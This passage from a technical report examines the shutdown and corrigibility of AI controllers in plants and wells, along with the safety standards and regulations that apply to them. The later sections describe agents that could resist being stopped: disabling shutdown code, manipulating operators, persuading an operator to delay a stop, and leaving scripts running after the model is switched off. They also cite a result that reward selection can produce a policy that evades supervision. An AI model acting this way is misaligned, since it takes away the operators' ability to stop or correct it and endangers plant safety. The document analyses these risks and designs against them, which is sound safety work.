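where $B$ is the net benefit of acting, which people learn only if they wait. This is the off-switch calculation again, with a test in place of the operator. Suppose raising the injection pressure in a reservoir would gain $10 million with probability 0.9, and would crack the seal at a cost of $40 million with probability 0.1. The option is worth 9 − 5 = $4 million. A test that revealed the strength of the seal would be worthwhile if the test and the delay together cost less than that.

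The method fails when waiting yields no new information. Injecting for another year at the same safe pressure may reveal little about the pressure at which the seal would crack. Waiting can also be the irreversible choice, as it is during a kick. Reservoir engineers also rarely face an all-or-nothing choice, because they decide how much to inject. Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the concept of option value* that some of the theory's conclusions need changing when the choice is a matter of degree.

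A second approach penalises an agent for making useful states unreachable. Nayebi uses a version called attainable utility preservation, which compares the expected results of an action with those of doing nothing:

$$\text{penalty}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{nothing}}[u_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{action}}[u_i]\,\Big|$$

Each $u_i$ is a score from 0 to 1 for something worth preserving, such as the plant's ability to restart or a working off switch. Ruining one of ten such things gives a penalty of 0.1.

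The formula's weakness is that it compares the agent's action with doing nothing. Suppose the pumps stop and the well will take a kick unless the agent closes the choke. Closing it changes the outcome, so the formula penalises preventing the kick as heavily as it would penalise causing it. An earlier measure, relative reachability, counts only lost options, so it doesn't penalise preventing the kick. But an agent that let the kick happen would still receive no penalty, because doing nothing would have had the same result. Engineers could instead compare the agent with a competent crew, but they would first have to program what a competent crew would do.

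Other researchers try to learn from data which changes are reversible, so that nobody has to list the states worth preserving. One way is to show a neural network two sets of readings from the same recording, in random order, and train it to estimate

$$\hat p(s,s')=\Pr(s\text{ came before }s')$$

Because a valve opens and closes many times, the network cannot predict which position came first, and $\hat p$ stays near 0.5. For a vessel rupture, which is permanent, $\hat p$ approaches 1. A filter can then block any action that would lead from $s$ to $s'$ if $\hat p$ is above a threshold such as 0.95.

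This works only for damage that sensors detect and that appears in the training data. At Ekofisk, the injection rate and pressure changed only slightly when water began to escape into the wrong rock. A network trained on those readings could easily have classified the change as reversible.

Control barrier functions come from control theory and set a firm limit that the agent cannot trade against reward. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ that is positive while the plant is in an acceptable state $x$ and zero at the edge. A filter between the agent and the valve then allows only commands that satisfy

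$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

The plant can approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. For the upper limit of the invented well, $h=470-p$, where $p$ is the bottom pressure in bar. With $\alpha=0.1$ per second, the pressure may rise by up to 1 bar a second at 460 bar but only 0.1 bar a second at 469. If the agent's command would break the rule, the filter replaces it with the closest one that complies.

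Barrier functions suit plants and wells better than the other methods because the filter corrects the agent without stopping it, so the choke keeps holding pressure. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model and the measurements. If the pressure estimate is 8 bar too low, the real pressure can reach 478 bar and fracture the rock while the filter keeps the estimate below 470 bar. If the choke is jammed, there may be no command that satisfies the rule.

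### How well the theory fits today's controllers

A fixed policy that moves a few valves has few ways to resist being stopped. The companies' accounts give no sign that the agent at Yokkaichi has a model of its operators or any access to the function that stops it. Soares and colleagues accept that simple agents are easy to switch off, but they think the problem begins when an agent can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or manipulating the people in charge. Four years without resistance at Yokkaichi are therefore no evidence about how a more capable agent would behave.

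Retraining could still produce a mild version of the problem without planning, as the Sarsa example shows. A company could check for it by training one policy with the takeover data and one without, then comparing how often each avoids conditions where operators used to step in.

Existing deployments and accidents are better evidence about late detection and unsafe stopping. On the Deepsea Bollsta, the crew reacted within seconds, but the BOP could not close in time. In the off-switch calculation, this failure counts as a certain error ($e=1$ for the harmful action), no matter how alert the crew were.

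Orseau and Armstrong's model suits cases where stopping is unsafe better than the off-switch game does, because an interruption switches the agent to a different policy instead of turning it off. An interrupted choke controller, for example, could hold the pressure at the bottom of the well at its current level while the pumps slow down. Their proof covers any interruption policy, but engineers must still find a safe one.

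"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves planned interruptions as an open problem. Before an end-of-shift handoff, an agent should ideally bring the plant to steady conditions that a person can easily take over. To do that, it has to take the coming interruption into account, which a safely interruptible agent learns not to do.

### What changes with agents that plan

Language-model agents have more ways to interfere with a correction. The models in Alhazmi's simulated plant could not control the software that screened their moves, but an agent that can send messages, change alarm limits or run code could interfere in most of the ways that worried Soares and colleagues. Its instructions may also include the procedure for taking it offline.

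The theorems alone don't establish whether such an agent would resist, because they describe agents that maximise a fixed score, and a language model does not do that in any simple sense. But reinforcement learning is often part of a language model's training, and Langlois and Everitt's experiment shows that selecting for reward can be enough to produce a policy that evades supervision.

The most likely form of interference in a control room is probably a persuasive explanation, like the analyst's at Marshall. A language model that convinced an operator to wait another ten minutes could do as much harm as one that disabled the stop button, even if its explanation was honest.

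A program that an agent starts, such as a script that gradually raises a feed rate overnight, may keep running after somebody switches off the model that wrote it. The stop function therefore has to cut off every such program's access to the DCS, and a simpler controller has to take over the valves at the same moment.

An agent that plans for a coming stop could also make the handoff easier by steadying the plant, finishing or cancelling its scripts, and telling the operator which valves it has moved. Engineers can test this in a simulator by announcing a shutdown when it would reduce the agent's reward, then comparing the agent's actions and messages with those from otherwise identical runs without the announcement.

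## Safety standards and regulators' rules for AI in control

Safety engineers can protect a plant without knowing how an AI agent would respond to a shutdown. They assume every controller fails sometimes, so they limit what it can command and install separate equipment that can bring the process to a safe state whatever the controller does. This approach is much older than machine learning, and most of the rules for AI in plants and wells build on it.

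### The logic of IEC 61511

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Engineers who follow it begin by listing the events that could start an accident at the plant. They estimate how often each will happen and how much harm it could do, then compare the resulting risk with the level the company has decided to tolerate. If the risk is too high, they divide the necessary reduction among the layers of protection. The safety instrumented system has to supply whatever reduction the other layers cannot.

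Its share determines its safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function makes the accident at least 10 times rarer, a SIL 2 function at least 100 times and a SIL 3 function at least 1,000 times. For a shut-off valve that staff test regularly, the average chance that it fails when the plant needs it is roughly

$$P\approx\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of hidden faults per year and $T$ is the number of years between tests. A valve that develops one hidden fault in 50 years, and that staff test every year, fails about one time in 100. Testing it every three years raises that to three times in 100. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024), in *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, DNV's review for the Norwegian regulator, warn that companies may cite AI monitoring as a reason to test less often. An AI that never touches a valve could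 weaken protection in this way.

Software has no comparable formula because engineers have no agreed way to calculate how often it will fail. The safety standards instead require specification, design and checking strict enough that engineers treat software failure as negligible next to hardware failure. A neural network fits this process badly because its behaviour comes from data and there is no full specification to check it against. DNV does not expect AI in the petroleum industry's safety functions in the near future. The logic of these functions is fairly simple, so the extra complexity of AI would be hard to justify.

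Requirements for ordinary controllers are much looser than those for protection systems, and suppliers can largely choose their own hardware and development methods. This makes it easier to use AI for control than for protection, but engineers are not allowed to claim much reliability for it.

### A layer-of-protection calculation

Engineers estimate how often an accident will happen by multiplying the frequency of the event that starts it by the chance that each protective layer fails. In this illustration, the layers are an operator and a safety instrumented system.

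| | Conventional control | AI control, no credit for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events per year | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the operator fails | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that the safety system fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accidents per year | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

The conventional plant has one accident in 10,000 years, while the plant with AI has one in 200 years, or fifty times the rate. The extra initiating events raise the rate fivefold, and losing the operator as a safeguard raises it another tenfold.

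The conventional figures are close to the most favourable ones a company may use. According to Markussen and colleagues, engineers must assume that a control function without a SIL will develop a dangerous undetected fault more than once in ten years. They may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for a layer that depends on a person. The AI figures are invented, and because records of AI incidents are missing, there is little data for estimating real figures.

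Risk can rise even if the AI is a better controller. Suppose it halves the initiating events to 0.05 a year, but operators have lost the practice or the time they need to step in. Accidents would then occur at a rate of 0.0005 a year, five times the original rate. The AI would have to prevent nine out of ten initiating events to make up for the loss of the operator. It is extreme to assume that operators never prevent an accident, but even if they failed only half the time, the accident rate for the plant in the table would still rise 25-fold.

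To get back to one accident in 10,000 years without an operator, the plant with 0.5 initiating events a year would need a safety system that fails only once in 5,000 demands, which is SIL 3. According to DNV, introducing AI could also mean replacing a safety function that people activate with an automatic one, which might require different types of sensors and more advanced logic. The business case for the agent should include any added safety costs as well as the steam savings.

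### When two layers share a sensor

Multiplying the chances is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that one in ten of the conventional plant's initiating events is a failure of a level sensor that the safety system also reads. In those cases the safety system receives a normal reading and does nothing. The accident rate becomes

$$0.1\times0.1\times(0.9\times0.01+0.1\times1)\approx0.0011$$

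or eleven times the original figure. If the operator's display depends on the same sensor, the operator cannot help in those cases either:

$$0.1\times(0.9\times0.1\times0.01+0.1\times1\times1)\approx0.01$$

That is one accident per century, a rate a hundred times worse than the original. Better valves and logic would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared sensor. The backup gas regulator at Merrimack Valley failed because of shared sensing.

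Markussen and colleagues point out that a manual override is not an independent barrier if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI. A stop button that exists only on the AI's own screen would therefore not count as one. A software fault can also corrupt the readings that both the AI and the operator rely on. For an advisory system, one remedy is to compare its results with those of a tool that works differently and contains no AI.

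### Limits on the AI's commands

The main international reference on AI in safety-related systems is ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an unchanged edition of it. One design in TR 5469 is a "safety cage", in which conventional software keeps the AI's output within an acceptable range. ENEOS Materials used similar rule-based limits at Yokkaichi.

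Choosing the range is difficult. If it is too narrow, the AI behaves like the limiter and the company gains nothing from using AI. A fixed output range is also usually unsuitable where the process keeps moving after the command changes, as TR 5469 explains.

For example, suppose a tank's highest safe level is 95 per cent, the level is rising by 2 percentage points a minute, and nothing is flowing out. The protection needs one minute to detect a problem, and the inlet valve then takes three minutes to close at a steady rate. The level rises by 2 points during detection and another 3 while the valve closes. The protection therefore has to act by 90 per cent, although 94 per cent would still be safe if the tank were not filling.

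Control barrier functions account for such movement, but they do not move the process back towards the middle of the safe region. TR 5469 therefore describes using them to trigger a switch to a conventional controller. In the tank, engineers might let the AI work up to 80 per cent, hand over to the conventional controller at 85 and trip the feed at 90. Keeping the AI's limit well below the trip also avoids needless shutdowns, which give staff a reason to bypass the trip.

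### Watchdogs and smooth transfer

A watchdog timer detects a controller that has stopped working. The controller sends it a signal at regular intervals, and if the signals stop, the watchdog switches to a backup. How long it can wait before switching depends on the process. In the invented well, friction adds 10 bar while the pumps run, and the pressure is 5 bar above the pore pressure. If the pumps slow to a stop over one minute, friction falls steadily with them, and if the choke has stopped responding, the 5 bar margin is gone in 30 seconds. The watchdog would have to act within a few seconds. At Yokkaichi, where operators used to adjust the valves every 15 minutes, it could probably wait a minute.

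A basic watchdog shows only that the program is running. An agent could send its signal on time while working from measurements that stopped updating an hour ago. Engineers can reduce this problem by making the signal depend on fresh data, but the signal still does not show that the agent's commands are sensible.

The backup also has to take over without jerking the valve. Suppose the AI has left an inlet valve 40 per cent open and the level is 5 points below its setpoint. A standby PI loop with $K_p=2$ adds 10 points for the present error. If its integral term still holds an old value of 60, the valve jumps to 70 per cent at the moment of transfer. To prevent this, the software first sets the integral term to

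$$I_0=u_{\text{AI}}-K_p\,e=40-10=30$$

where $u_{\text{AI}}$ is the AI's last valve position and $e$ is the error. The valve then starts at 40 per cent and moves gradually.

Engineers call this bumpless transfer. It works well if the AI stops while the process is running normally, but it preserves any mistake the AI has just made. If a monitor has caught the AI moving a valve in a dangerous direction, it may be better to move the valve quickly to a preset position.

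People need more time to take over than equipment does. If an operator needs about ten minutes to understand a crisis, the AI should hand over to a conventional controller that can hold the process for at least that long, until the operator can take over. CISA advises owners to set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to non-AI control, and to add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety procedures. It also recommends logging the AI's actions under a separate identity, which would make it much easier to tell an operator's override from the AI's next action.

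### A return state for each phase

The backup has to bring the process to a different state depending on the work being done. A design for the invented well and a heat-producing reactor might look like this.

| Phase | Return state |
|---|---|
| Drilling with the pumps on | A conventional controller holds the choke pressure and the pumps keep running |
| Pumps slowing down to add pipe | The pumps hold their present rate while the conventional controller takes over the choke |
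| Pumps off | The closed choke traps between 5 and 29 bar |
| Reactor before the reaction starts | The feed stops |
| Reaction under way | The feed stops, but cooling and stirring continue |

The backup has to identify the current phase of the operation, and SLB's engineers found that recognising what a rig is doing is one of the difficult parts of automated drilling. A crew could confirm the phase before each change, which would take a few seconds.

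Some equipment cannot safely be switched off. DNV gives the examples of systems that hold a floating rig in position and keep it level. Companies protect these systems with a second, independent control function. This backup works only if the first function's failure is detected in time. Where no automatic check can do that, detection depends on the operator.

### Binding rules in Norway and the EU

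Norway's petroleum regulations are binding and apply to every technology. In May 2025 the regulator, Havtil, sent companies a memorandum explaining what the regulations mean for AI. Where the rules already require fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown and process safety systems to be independent, companies must keep them independent even if they add AI to them. Companies must also test AI under fault and accident conditions as well as in normal operation, train its users and hold exercises for them. Havtil wrote that where AI is important for safety, users must be able to monitor and control it "in a safe and effective manner at all times". Companies would find this hard to show for an AI that acts faster than a driller can follow.

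The regulations mostly state the result a company must achieve and let it choose how. Havtil's guidelines recommend standards, including IEC 61511, which are not legally binding, but a company that chooses another method must document that it is at least as good. The recommended standards give less guidance on AI, and Havtil's *Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor* acknowledges that the regulations may lack references to useful AI standards.

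The EU's AI Act is also binding. Among the AI systems it permits, it sets the strictest requirements for those it classes as "high-risk". These include safety components in products such as machinery and equipment for explosive atmospheres, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. They also include safety components in the supply of gas, water, heating or electricity.

The Act leaves unclear whether an AI that controls a gas plant belongs to the second group. It defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Markussen and colleagues conclude that any AI that could interrupt gas deliveries would count. The Act's preamble supports a narrower reading, because it describes these components as protecting the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. A controller that runs the process is necessary,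 so it might not count. The status of advisory systems is also unclear, since the Act exempts some AI that only prepares or improves human work.

The EU AI Act requires risk management, documentation and human oversight for high-risk AI. Supervisors must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be made aware that people tend to rely too much on AI.

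The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. As adopted, its high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as gas supply, and from 2 August 2027 for safety components in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so companies should check the current text of the Act. Under the original text, most high-risk systems already in use when the requirements begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a plant could run an older agent for years without meeting them.

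### Voluntary guidance

TR 5469 contains no binding requirements. It sorts AI into levels by its role. At levels A and B, the AI is part of a safety function or helps engineers develop one. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D it has no effect because it is sufficiently separate. An AI that moves valves would usually fit level C, since the example given for that level is AI that changes how often the safety system has to act.

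Under this classification, training at levels A to C has to finish before the AI goes into use, and only level D allows it to continue. The patent for the Yokkaichi algorithm allows an agent to keep learning on the running plant, so a company following TR 5469 could not use that option for a level C controller.

TR 5469 also sorts AI by how well engineers can justify its safety. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when the report appeared in 2024, unless the AI is at level D. Deep-learning models are likely to be in Class II or III. The report gives companies a useful vocabulary but no route to approval for some of the AI they most want to use.

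The standards bodies are developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. ISO/IEC registered the first, on requirements, in May 2024. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second as guidance, including on using conventional safety functions to protect a system that contains AI. The third is a set of examples, and ISO/IEC reports that the comment period on a draft closed in April 2026.

In 2024, DNV called for joint guidelines on the safe use of AI because the petroleum industry had none. The oil producers' association IOGP (2026) has since published principles for responsible AI that cover transparent decisions, compliance, operational safety and governance. The principles are voluntary, and at 18 pages they are probably too short to set requirements for AI controllers as detailed as those IEC 61511 sets for safety systems.

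The voluntary guidance from US and allied agencies is the most direct about closed-loop mode. CISA advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI may respond too slowly. It also wants suppliers to tell customers if they find that their AI can take inappropriate actions.

### Unforeseen hazards and slow harm

Independent layers act only at limits set in advance. Bergh, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, gives the example of an AI that should respond to kicks but fails to recognise the combination of readings that signals one, because its training data had too few unusual cases. The independent layers might not act either, since a kick can occur without any single reading crossing a limit.

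The usual reply is that designers have to foresee the dangerous condition, not every way of reaching it. A high-pressure trip with its own sensor works whether the cause is a neural network, a stuck valve or a tired operator. This argument holds where a few measurements define the safe range, as in many vessels. Where they do not, someone has to infer the danger from the other information on the screens, and a safety assessment can credit that person with reducing the risk by a factor of 10 at most.

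TR 5469 describes another kind of protection, a monitor that checks whether the AI's inputs resemble its training data and switches to a backup if they do not. Checking each reading separately is unlikely to be enough, because 20 sensors that can each read low, normal or high have about 3.5 billion possible combinations, and most will not be in the training data. A monitor that checks combinations could detect unfamiliar ones, but many of those would be harmless, and each false alarm would cause a switch to the backup, which has its own risks. If the monitor is a learned model, engineers also have to show that it does not fail on the same inputs as the AI.

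Harm that builds up slowly within the limits is a harder problem. At Ekofisk, water escaped into the wrong rock for years while the readings at the well changed only slightly, so an ordinary trip would probably never have triggered. Companies can limit accumulated amounts as well as momentary values. For example, permission to inject could expire every three months unless a seabed survey found nothing unusual. At 15,000 barrels a day, a leak could then release about 1.4 million barrels before the next survey, compared with up to 12 million at Ekofisk.

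A survey after three months might also miss the bulge, which would be about 3 centimetres instead of 25 if the seabed rose in proportion to the escaped water. Shorter intervals therefore reduce the damage only if the bulge is still large enough for the instruments to detect. In a plant, keeping a running total of the flows into and out of each vessel serves the same purpose and costs less. It would probably have revealed the slow build-up of liquid that the screening missed in Alhazmi's simulations.

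Some people think these protections are not enough. Ludvigsen, quoted in Havtil's *On human terms*, wants to keep machine learning out of control systems until there is documented evidence that it is reliable and that people can retain control. Taken literally, this would exclude the agent at Yokkaichi, where operators have minutes to respond and separate safety systems remain active. Independent protection exists so that companies can use controllers whose reliability they cannot prove. Ludvigsen's position is stronger for a choke during a connection, because the well needs continuous control and a person may not have time to take over.

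The aviation, rail and car industries handle such functions by developing the controller itself to a very high standard. Markussen and colleagues call this by far the most demanding approach, and suppliers usually have to spread its cost over many identical systems. An aircraft maker can do that more easily than the owner of a single chemical plant.
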